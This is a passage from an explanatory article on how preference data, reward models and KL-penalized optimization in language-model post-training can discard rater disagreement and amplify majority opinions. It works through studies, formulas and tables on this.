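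Averaging preserves the strength of people's judgments, which a majority vote loses. If two people disagree that a response is toxic and a third strongly agrees, the average is the midpoint of the scale, while the majority vote is "disagree". In another experiment, the five-point scale reduced toxicity more than a yes-or-no version did (0.242 against 0.198), which also suggests that more detailed ratings help. However, averaging hides disagreement, so its success is weak evidence for the value of keeping minority views. A less toxic model also doesn't necessarily express more views.

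### Mixing two groups' opinions

To test how training treats disagreement, researchers need to know how much of it the training data contain. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built data with a known level of disagreement from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew polls. They compared three pairs of groups: Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with a high school education or less, and Evangelical Protestants and everyone else. For each pair, they kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. That left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

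The researchers trained models on half of the questions, using 25 reworded versions of each. They then tested the models on the original wording of those questions (the covered questions) and on the other half (the uncovered questions).

For each pair of groups, they made 11 training sets, in which the share of answers from the first group, p, rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. In the 30% set for party, for example, 30% of the answers were the Democrats' most common answer and 70% were the Republicans'.

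They started from the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B and used three training methods, each of which takes in the mixture differently:

- In SFT, the model imitates the first group's answer in a share p of the examples and the second group's answer in the rest.
- In DPO, every example contains both groups' answers, and the first group's answer is the preferred one in a share p of the examples.
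- GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, here eight, and training makes the ones that score above the average of that set more likely. For each prompt, the reward takes the first group's answer as the target with probability p and scores all eight answers against it.

Liu and colleagues compared five training paths: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO or GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. In the longer paths, every stage before the last used a 50/50 mixture.

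They measured which group a model sided with by taking its most probable answer to each question. If n₁ is the number of answers that match the first group's most common answer, and n₂ is the number that match the second group's, then

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂).

A score of 0.5 means that the model sides equally often with each group. The amplification score is how much further the model leans than its training data:

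amplification = agreement − p if p is above 0.5, and p − agreement if p is below 0.5.

Suppose 70% of the training answers are Democratic, and the model gives the Democratic answer to 84 out of 100 questions, the Republican answer to 14 and some other answer to 2. Its agreement is 84/98, or 0.86, and its amplification is 0.16.

The first two columns of figures in this table average the published amplification scores, in percentage points, over the three models and three pairs of groups. Each score is an average over the eight uneven mixtures from 10% to 90% and can be at most 25. The last column is explained below.

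| Training path | Amplification, covered questions | Amplification, uncovered questions | Confidence after a 50/50 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15 | −5 | below 0.25 |
| SFT, DPO | +17 | −7 | about 0.7 |
| SFT, GRPO | +9 | −8 | about 0.5 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4 | −10 | above 0.9 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +13 | −9 | nearly 0.8 |

On the covered questions, all five paths amplified the imbalance in the data on average, and the two that end in GRPO amplified it least. Only one of the 45 combinations of model, path and pair of groups had a negative score. For example, Llama had an agreement score of 0.72 after SFT on data that were 60% Democratic, and 0.75 after balanced SFT followed by DPO on a 60% mixture. After DPO on data in which 70% of the answers came from college graduates, its score was 0.97.

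These results imply that representative raters alone would not produce a representative model. If a panel matched the population exactly and 60% of its choices favoured one side, the model could still take that side on three questions out of four, as we would expect from the theory of preference optimization.

On questions the training data did not cover, the models' answers moved toward the data's opinions, especially for mixtures between 30% and 70%, and then levelled off. The models usually leaned less than the data did. So opinions in the training data on one set of questions affect a model's answers to others, but more weakly.

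### Leaning to one side and being certain

A model can have an amplification score above zero without having lost variety, because the agreement score counts only the most probable answer. For example, a model that gives the Democratic answer to every question 70% of the time reproduces a 70/30 mixture perfectly. But its most probable answer is always the Democratic one, so its agreement score is 1.0 and it appears to amplify the imbalance as much as possible.

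Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with a score that uses the full distribution of answers. Amplification persisted, but it was lower for all five paths and fell most for SFT. They note that the ranking of the paths may depend on the score used.

The new score doesn't fully solve the problem either. It measures whether a model's answers are closer to those of real Democrats or real Republicans, and the two groups answer many of these questions similarly. Suppose that 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose the first of two options. A model that chooses it 70% of the time does so more often than Democrats do, so its score is 1.0, even if 70% is the share in its training data.

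The last column of the table gives more direct evidence of narrowing. It shows confidence, which is 1 minus the normalized entropy of the model's answer, so a model that always chooses the same option scores 1. A model that reproduced a 50/50 mixture of two answers would score 0 on a question with two options and 0.5 on a question with four. SFT's confidence is in that range, as expected from training that rewards matching the frequencies in the data. All three paths that include DPO produced much higher confidence, even though their training data were evenly split.

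The training sequence with the least amplification, SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO, also produced the most certain answers. After balanced training, such a model gives the Democratic answer on about half of the questions and the Republican answer on the other half, with near certainty each time. Its answers are therefore balanced overall but vary little on any one question.

Liu and colleagues suggest that this path amplifies little because DPO has already made the model so certain that its eight sampled answers are nearly identical. The answers then earn similar rewards, so GRPO has little to learn from. If so, the low amplification means the last stage barely changed the model, not that the model represents the mixture faithfully.

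Amplification largely disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Agreement then rose roughly in line with each group's share of the answers in the data. (GPT-5.4 wrote the reasoning in the SFT and DPO examples to fit the answer the researchers had assigned.) By the end of their reasoning, though, the models were nearly certain of their answer at every mixture. The researchers let each model write only its most likely chain of reasoning. Other chains might have led to other answers, so this test doesn't show whether a reasoning model would vary its answer from one run to the next.

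More seriously, the models seem to have learned partly which option number to choose. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, the effect of the training mixture usually reversed too, so models trained on more Democratic answers gave more Republican ones. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect, especially after DPO or GRPO. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how training methods treat an uneven mixture of targets than of how a model acquires political opinions.

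Amplification still occurred after several other changes, including new random seeds and training that started from already tuned models. Adding five times as many general-knowledge questions as opinion questions to the SFT data didn't remove it either.

### Whether balanced data can undo a leaning

In practice, raters judge a model that has already been through SFT and may have picked up a stance there, as Bhatia and colleagues found. Liu and colleagues tested whether further training can undo such a stance. They used SFT to make 11 versions of Llama whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, then trained each one further on every mixture.

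A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data brought all 11 versions back to 0.5, while DPO on balanced data left them close to where they started. DPO could undo a strong leaning only when a clear majority of the preferred answers in the data came from the opposing group. Training sequences that included both DPO and GRPO were even harder to correct. When GRPO came last, no data mixture could bring four of the 11 Llama versions, five of the Qwen3 versions, or eight of the OLMo 2 versions back to 0.5.

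SFT used a learning rate 40 times that of DPO and GRPO, which may explain part of this. Even so, the result casts doubt on the idea that a representative panel at the preference stage can correct a model's opinions. If SFT has given the model a strong leaning, balanced preferences may leave most of it in place.

A leaning can also pass from one model to another through data that have nothing to do with opinions. Liu and colleagues took pairs of Llama models that leaned in opposite directions, had them answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, and trained smaller student models on the answers. The two models in a pair were 63 percentage points apart in agreement on average. The students trained on their answers were only 1.5 to 5.6 points apart on the covered opinion questions, depending on the student model, but the average difference was in the expected direction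 for all three student models.

A developer could therefore recruit an ideal panel and still pass on some of another model's leanings through SFT data that a chatbot wrote.

### What the raters have to choose from

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are grieving. One rater wants the answer to mention faith, and another prefers a secular answer. If all the answers they can choose from are secular, their choices won't show that they disagree. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, argue that this usually happens when developers collect preferences.

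The researchers first measured what people want. The polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. One was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers picked the other three by hand, one balanced and two that leaned towards opposite values.

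The analysis used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, to secular-rational values, such as reason and social change. The other runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as individual autonomy. In all five countries, people's choices clustered around the balanced answers, but each of the four possible combinations of values had many people who clearly leaned towards it.

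Zhang and colleagues then had 21 models answer the same prompts 20 times each, and a judge based on GPT-4o compared the answers with the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people had scores at least as high as the models' lowest scores on both dimensions. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

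The 41% figure counts people who are more secular than any of the models as matched, which makes the models look better. The main analysis also excludes every case in which a person chose the default Llama answer. Those are the cases in which people were happiest with an ordinary model's answer, so excluding them may make the models look worse.

Sampling several answers from one model produced little variety. On average, only 15% of four-answer sets included at least one answer that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% included at least one that leaned towards survival values. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help, because answers can differ in wording without differing in values.

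Zhang and colleagues raised the figures to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values by asking a model to write all four answers at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely.

Researchers tested whether the choice of answers affects what a model can learn. They used the prompts from PRISM but replaced the human raters with a GPT-4o judge that always preferred the answer closer to one chosen value, so a failure to learn that value couldn't result from raters who were too alike or who outvoted each other. They compared three sources of answers: one Llama model sampled independently, the 21 models that wrote PRISM's original answers, and one Llama model instructed to write diverse answers. They then trained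 two Llama models to favour each of four values with SFT, DPO and GRPO.

With independently sampled answers, the trained models beat their original versions about as often as chance would predict, even when the answers came from 21 models. With deliberately diverse answers, they won about 70% to 90% of the time. A rater with a firm preference evidently can't teach it to a model if none of the available answers expresses it. Bhatia and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after finding that ordinary preference data changed models' stances only moderately.

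The same judge chose the preferred answers and scored the trained models, so the win rates may partly reflect its own idea of, say, traditional values. This is less of a problem when comparing sources, since they all had the same judge. More importantly, each model learned a single value. A model that beats its original version on traditional values 90% of the time has moved towards one pole and hasn't necessarily become more varied. Diverse answers let raters express minority preferences, but Liu and colleagues' results suggest that training on a mixture of those preferences would still favour the majority.

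Zhang and colleagues used their sampling method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The raters came from a data-labelling platform, not from the YouGov samples, and earned between $28 and $90 an hour depending on their country and education. A subset of 2,215 raters is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. In the first turn of each conversation, the raters chose among three deliberately diverse answers and a default answer from Llama.

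At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment, so researchers can see how opinion splits on a single prompt, which they can't do with HH-RLHF or PRISM. They could use those prompts to repeat Liu and colleagues' experiment with real preferences and full written answers. They would train a model on a known split of choices, sample its answers many times and count how often each side appears.

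## What a single reward score discards

In RLHF, the reward model turns raters' choices into one number per answer. This step can lose disagreement that the raters expressed, even if the developer recruited a varied panel and showed it a wide range of answers.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that a rater picks answer a over answer b depends only on the gap between their scores:

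P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. To fit the scores, developers train the reward model to give a high probability to the choices that raters made. If a share p of raters chose a, the average loss for that pair is

L = −p ln P(a over b) − (1 − p) ln(1 − P(a over b)).

This is the log loss from the first section, applied to choices instead of words, so it is lowest when the predicted probability equals p. A 55/45 split therefore produces a gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

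Very different groups of raters can produce that gap. Suppose 55% of raters want higher taxes and always choose answer A, while 45% oppose them and always choose B. Then suppose instead that every rater finds the two answers about equally good and randomly picks A 55% of the time. The reward model learns the same gap of 0.20 in both cases. The Bradley–Terry model assumes something like the second case, in which everyone shares one set of scores and random noise makes their choices vary. The model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*.

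Many developers discard disagreement among raters before they train a reward model. When several people rate the same pair of responses, alignment datasets typically record only the majority's choice, according to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025). A 55/45 split then looks the same as a unanimous vote.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the disagreements in preference datasets into ten categories and traced most of them to causes such as response style or an underspecified prompt, rather than to random noise. For example, if a prompt just asks about Paris, one rater may want its history and another may want travel tips. Disagreements with identifiable causes often don't reflect different values, so a reward model that ignores a disagreement isn't necessarily discarding a viewpoint.

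### Whose ranking the scores follow

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what happens when raters differ in *hidden context*, their term for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's politics and the instructions the rater was following.

They proved that the fitted scores rank answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count here is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. (Their definition also counts a tie between the answer and itself, which changes the numbers but not the order.) The proof assumes unlimited data, raters who compare every pair equally often, and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

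The reasoning is short. The loss reaches its minimum when, for every answer, the win rate that the model predicts, averaged over its opponents, equals the average win rate in the data. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent. The order of the scores must therefore match the order of the average win rates. (Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores, because an answer that always wins would otherwise have no finite best score.)

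Suppose a contested question has three possible answers: A argues for one side, B argues for the other, and the third is balanced. 55% of raters rank them A, balanced, B, and 45% rank them B, balanced, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against balanced | Wins against B | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 |
| Balanced | 45% | – | 55% | 0.50 |
| B | 45% | 45% | – | 0.45 |

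The majority's one-sided answer gets the highest score, although 45% of raters like it least and nobody puts the balanced answer last. The fitted scores are about 0.13 for the majority's answer, 0 for the balanced answer and −0.13 for the minority's answer. These gaps are small, but a language model still earns the highest average score by always giving the top answer, as the first section showed.

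Other raters can produce the opposite result. Suppose 45% rank the answers, from best to worst, as B, balanced, A, while 30% rank them A, balanced, B, and 25% rank them balanced, A, B.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against balanced | Wins against B | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 30% | 55% | 0.425 |
| Balanced | 70% | – | 55% | 0.625 |
| B | 45% | 45% | – | 0.45 |

Here the balanced answer wins easily, although only a quarter of the raters rank it first. This may be one reason why tuned models write so many overviews of both sides, a pattern Lake and colleagues found in Llama 2 Chat. The scores can also favour one side or the balanced answer without any change to the raters' instructions.

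Of the other two answers, B scores higher than A, even though 55% of raters prefer A, because A does so badly against the balanced answer. A reward model fitted to these choices predicts that raters would pick B over A about 52% of the time, when 45% do. If the raters had compared only A and B, A would have won with 55%. Which side scores higher therefore depends on what other answers are in the pool, and a language model usually writes the pool.

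*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can pass over a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other option head-to-head. Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers in the order A, balanced, B, and 45% rank them balanced, B, A. A beats each of the others with 55% of the votes, but the balanced answer wins the Borda count, 0.725 to A's 0.55, because every rater prefers it to B.

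Raters could exploit this by misreporting their preferences. If the 55% who like A best pretended to prefer B to the balanced answer, the balanced answer's score would fall to 0.45, B's would rise to 0.50 and A would win with 0.55. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have this kind of incentive. Individual raters seldom know how others will choose, so the risk is probably greatest when an organised group supplies much of the feedback.

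The theorem describes an ideal case that differs from practice in several ways. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites Dai and Fleisig's objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write endless answers and changes as developers collect data. Many datasets also have a single rating per prompt, so the reward model has to generalise from choices about other questions. The Borda result is best read as describing what a well-fitted reward model tends towards, and the actual ranking of answers to any one question could easily differ.

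### How much people care

A comparison records which answer a rater prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training on their choices teaches the chatbot to mention it less.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the information makes an answer 1 point less useful to 80% of users and 20 points more useful to the other 20%. Including it raises average usefulness by 3.2 points, but the answer without it still wins 80% of the comparisons and gets the higher score. A system that asked users to rate each answer's usefulness and fitted the average would rank the answer with the information higher.

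Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average benefit, even with unlimited data. They also show that the Borda count is equivalent to replacing how much each rater values an answer with its percentile among all the answers, then averaging the percentiles over raters. A rater's favorite answer gets the top percentile whether they desperately need it or only mildly prefer it to the others.

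This hurts minorities with a lot at stake, as in the Pell Grant example, but it can also prevent a small group with extreme feelings from outweighing everyone else. The scores rank answers by average benefit if raters differ only by random noise of the same kind on every answer. *Diverging Preferences* found a similar assumption to be wrong for most disagreements.

### Reward models on close and disputed answers

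In their Artificial Hivemind study, Jiang and colleagues tested how well existing reward models track people's judgments of open-ended answers. Preference datasets usually have only a few ratings per item, so the researchers collected 25 for each. People rated the quality of 750 single answers and compared 500 pairs, spread over 50 questions.

The researchers then compared the average human judgment with the scores of six highly ranked reward models and four model judges (GPT-4o and Prometheus, each with two sets of grading instructions). They also tried 56 ordinary language models, using the perplexity of an answer as its score. The table shows some of the correlations for the paired comparisons, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The last column covers the 300 pairs that raters most often judged similar in quality.

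| Source of the score | All 500 pairs | 300 closest pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B reward model | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| INF-ORM 70B reward model | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Nemotron 70B reward model | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Skywork 27B reward model | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o as judge, overall quality | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity | 0.43 | 0.25 |

Correlations also fell on the pairs that raters disagreed about most, for example from 0.43 to 0.25 for the perplexity scores of Llama 3.1 8B. Jiang and colleagues suspect that reward models do badly on close and disputed cases because they are trained mostly on pairs of answers that differ clearly in quality and on which raters agree.

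At least part of the drop would happen with any scorer. When people find two answers about equally good, the small differences in their average judgments depend heavily on which 25 people took part, so no model could predict them well. This is a weaker explanation for the low figures across all 500 pairs. For most of the language models, perplexity, which measures only how predictable a text is, tracked people's judgments about as well as the best reward model did and better than the other reward models.

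Jiang and colleagues see a risk that reward models will make language models' answers less varied. If people on average rate two answers equally but a reward model scores one higher, training will favour that answer. This would narrow a model's answers even if its raters had no majority view. The mechanism is plausible, but the correlations don't show how large the score gaps are between answers that people rate equally, and the study didn't train a language model with any of these reward models. Few of the questions concern contested opinions, so the result may not apply to politics or morals.

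### Several reward models instead of one

Halpern and colleagues propose replacing the single reward model with a small set of weighted reward models. They aim for *pairwise calibration*, meaning that for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward models that score the first answer higher equals the share of people who prefer it. In the first example above, two reward models are enough for perfect calibration. One ranks the answers A, balanced, B and has a weight of 0.55, and the other ranks them in reverse and has a weight of 0.45. The second example needs three reward models, one for each group.

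A developer would then fine-tune a separate language model on each reward model. The system could give people a range of views by showing answers from all the language models side by side. It could also pick one language model at random for each request, in proportion to the weights, which would aim at distributional pluralism. Or it could pick the one that best matches a user's stated preferences.

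Halpern and colleagues show that the set can be small. About 1/(4ε) reward models can bring the average squared error between the weights and the true shares down to ε, for the same reason that a few people polled at random give a rough estimate of how everyone would vote. Five reward models are enough for an average squared error of 0.05, or a typical error of about 22 percentage points, and 25 are enough for a typical error of 10 points. Halpern and colleagues also show that removing the reward models that disagree most with the population worsens calibration by only a limited amount. That would screen out extreme views, and perhaps some harmless rare ones too.

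To train such a set, Halpern and colleagues fit a first reward model to the share of raters who preferred each answer. They fit the next one to the errors that remain, adjust the weights, and repeat. The method needs several ratings per pair but no information about who the raters are. They tried it on four datasets with sets of up to eight reward models built from Llama 3 8B. People supplied the ratings in three datasets, and the fourth uses scores from models.

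On all four datasets, a group of two to four reward models matched the vote shares in new data better than any single reward model that always picks the majority's answer could. The gains levelled off at around six models. The models in each group also ranked answers differently from one another, though their rankings were more alike on a small dataset of summaries.

This comparison is a little unfair to the single reward model because it assumes the model always sides with the majority, which gives a squared error of at least 0.2025 (0.45 squared) on every 55/45 pair. A Bradley–Terry model can also be read as predicting percentages, and a score gap of 0.20 predicts 55%. In the first example, the fitted scores predict between 53% and 57% for three pairs where the true figure is 55%. Halpern and colleagues use the stricter reading because a language model trained hard on a reward ends up almost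 always choosing the higher-scoring answer. Their result shows that ordinary preference data contain usable information about disagreement, and that a ranking of answers loses it. A single set of scores can keep much of that information, but a language model trained to maximise those scores loses it.

Pairwise choices also lose information that no reward model can recover, such as how many people rank each answer first. Suppose half of raters rank the answers A, balanced, B, and the other half rank them B, balanced, A. In a second population, raters are divided equally among all six possible rankings. Both populations split 50/50 on every pair, but the balanced answer is nobody's favourite in the first and the favourite of a third of people in the second. A pairwise-calibrated set could fit either population, so it might give the balanced answer a third of the time even if nobody ranks it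 first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest asking raters to rank several answers or pick the best of a larger set.

They sampled 100 answers to each of 50 prompts from an SFT model and checked how each reward model ranked them. They did not fine-tune a language model on each reward model, so it is unknown whether the resulting chatbots would express more viewpoints. They also caution that matching the public's preferences isn't always appropriate, since a neutral answer may be safer on highly contested issues.

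### Scores with a spread

A cheaper repair is to keep one reward model and have it predict two numbers for each answer, an average score μ and a spread σ. The probability that a rater prefers a to b is then

P(a over b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. An answer that divides people should get a large spread, and one that everyone finds mediocre should get a small one.

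Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF. In half of its comparisons, raters chose the more helpful answer, and in the other half they chose the more harmless one, but the reward model doesn't see which instruction the raters followed. The researchers measured how much of the variation in scores came from the answers rather than from hidden context. This share was 0.89 for a model trained only on the helpfulness data, 0.77 for one trained only on the harmlessness data, and 0.53 for one trained on both. The method could therefore detect that the data mixed two standards.

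They then used the spread to make the reward model cautious, by scoring each answer near the bottom of its predicted range. One cautious version predicted probabilities for a fixed set of scores instead of a mean and spread. It preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on 13.4% of prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, compared with 25.1% for a standard reward model. Accuracy in picking the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. This caution helps safety, but on questions of opinion it would lower an answer's score because some people object to it, which would probably narrow the range of views further.

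Fang and colleagues argue that comparisons alone can't determine the spread of an answer's reward. A 55/45 split between two answers fits a gap of 0.13 between their average rewards with a combined spread of 1 just as well as it fits a gap of 1.3 with a combined spread of 10. They add rough grades that record whether each answer passes a low bar and a high bar. If the bars are at −1 and 1, an answer with an 84% chance of passing the low bar and a 16% chance of passing the high one has an average of 0 and a spread of about 1. If the chances are 60% and 40%, the average is still 0 but the spread is about 4.

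The researchers trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B on datasets with several ratings per pair, and measured how often each picked the better of two answers in two benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE-P. These are the results for two of the four datasets, with a DeepSeek model supplying the grades:

| Reward model | RewardBench (MultiPref data) | PPE-P (MultiPref data) | RewardBench (HelpSteer3 data) | PPE-P (HelpSteer3 data) |
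|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, vote shares | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Bradley–Terry, majority's choice | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| Mean and spread | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Mean and spread, with grades | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

Predicting a spread made little difference until the researchers added the grades, which helped a lot on RewardBench but hardly at all on PPE-P. The grades may have helped simply because they bring in the judgment of a much stronger model. They are also an odd source of information about disagreement, since they are one model's scores for each answer and don't record how people differ.

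Fang and colleagues then trained a small language model with PPO on these reward models. With the grades, the language model's quality stayed high throughout training. With the spread but no grades, or with majority labels, quality soon fell as the model learned to exploit flaws in the reward. When they used the reward models to pick the best of several answers, scoring each answer near the bottom of its range gave the best results. But they measured quality with another single-score reward model, UltraRM-13b, and didn't measure the range of views. The study supports variance prediction as a way to get better answers, but doesn't show whether it gives more varied ones.

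Some narrowing must have a cause other than a score's inability to represent disagreement. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, DPO on evenly split preferences made the models much more certain than SFT had. DPO has no reward model, but its loss uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with the language model's own probabilities in place of the scores. If DPO had fitted the even split exactly, the two answers would have tied and the loss would not have pushed the models away from the reference model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) links the loss of variety to stronger optimization of a reward, which concentrates a model's probability on a few high-scoring answers. In RLHF, the weight of the KL penalty largely determines how concentrated the probability becomes.

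## How optimization amplifies a majority

Even if a developer recruits representative raters and fits a reward model that predicts their choices exactly, the finished model can give the majority's answer far more often than the raters chose it. The cause is the training objective, the quantity that the optimizer tries to maximize.

### The KL-penalized objective

In RLHF, the model learns to score well while a KL penalty holds it near the reference model. For a single prompt, the optimizer looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximize

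J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)],

where r(y) is the reward for answer y, and π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for it. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the reference model, and the penalty weight β sets how much it counts.

The best π has an exact formula. To find it, note that r(y) equals β ln e^(r(y)/β), so everything fits under one logarithm:

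J(π) = β Σ π(y) ln[π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / π(y)].

Now add up π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) over all the answers, call the total Z, and divide by it to get a set of probabilities that sum to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

In terms of π*, the objective becomes

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every model. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. The best model is therefore π*, which gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). DPO has the same optimum.

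With only two answers, it is easier to work with the odds of A against B:

π*(A)/π*(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β).

### When raters split 60/40

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. A correct Bradley–Terry reward model gives A a lead of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the reference model's odds by 1.5 to the power 1/β. This table shows how often the best model answers A:

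| Penalty weight β | Reference model splits 50/50 | Reference gives A 20% | Reference gives A 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 27% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 36% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 94% | 99.6% |

Only the top left cell, where the reference model splits evenly and β is 1, matches the raters' 60/40 split. With the same reference model and a β of 0.1, the odds of A over B are 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, so B appears in fewer than one answer in 50. Someone who asked 16 times would have about a one in four chance of seeing B.

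Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, write that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of raters prefer an answer and β is 0.1, the model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time.

Optimization also amplifies the most common answer when there are more than two options. On the four-option question from the first section, people split 40/30/20/10. If the reward model reproduces those shares and the reference model is uniform, a model optimized with a β of 0.1 answers A 94.6% of the time and B 5.3%. It gives D, the view of one person in ten, about once in a million answers.

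DPO amplifies the majority for the same reason. Its loss is lowest when β times the *change* in the log odds of A against B equals ln 1.5. If β is 0.1, the log odds have to change by ten times ln 1.5.

A larger β would avoid this, but it keeps the trained model closer to the reference model's own leaning. In the middle column of the table, the reference model gives A only 20% of the time. With a β of 1, training raises that to just 27%, although 60% of raters prefer A. A β of about 0.23 would produce 60% here, but the right value differs from question to question.

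The value of β also means little by itself, because the formula contains only the ratio r/β. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that real reward models are imperfect, and that dividing their scores by β may bring them closer to the true rewards. If a reward model's score gaps were ten times too small, a β of 0.1 would correct them exactly, without amplifying the majority. The figures above assume that the scores have the right scale.

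### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case in which a tuned model virtually disregards what a minority prefers. A small β is one cause. The reference model is another, and it can cause collapse even when β is 1 and the reward model is perfect. If the reference model never gives an answer, no reward can make the tuned model give it, because tuning multiplies the reference model's probabilities and a probability of zero stays zero. If the reference model gives answer A 1% of the time and 60% of raters prefer A, tuning raises that only to 1.5%.

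To measure how unevenly reference models split probability between two responses, the researchers drew a pair of responses to each prompt from Llama 2 7B and the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, then calculated the first response's share of the pair's combined probability. That share was usually close to 0 or 1. The reward model's preferences between the same responses were spread much more evenly.

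They suspect that response length is responsible. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a 30-token response is about a thousand times less likely than a 20-token one, regardless of what they argue.

The finding is weaker evidence about opinions than it first appears because many different responses can argue for the same side. The probability that a model expresses a view is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that express it, so two views could be nearly equally likely even if the probabilities of two particular texts differ a thousandfold. If all texts expressing the same view earned the same reward, the formula would apply directly to these sums. If the rewards vary, a small β gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring texts, so the view with the best-scoring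 answers can become more likely than the other even when its typical answer scores no higher.

### Whether the penalty prevents collapse

GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the usual objective itself leads to mode collapse, the concentration of a model's output on a few of the possible answers. The formula supports this claim when β is small, because the target then has nearly all its probability on one answer. A better optimizer would only make the model reach that target more reliably.

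Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, go further and argue that collapse is inevitable for any model that maximizes its average reward. They study how the probabilities change as training proceeds. If p_i is the current probability of answer i, and a_i is its reward minus the model's current average reward, then under idealized training

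d/dt ln(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

Each answer's update is multiplied by its own probability, so common answers gain faster than rare ones that are just as good. Suppose answers A and B both earn a reward of 1 and a bad answer earns 0, and the model gives them 40%, 30% and 30% of the time. The average reward is 0.7, so A and B each score 0.3 above average. The update is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for A and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for B, so A's lead grows even though the raters like both equally.

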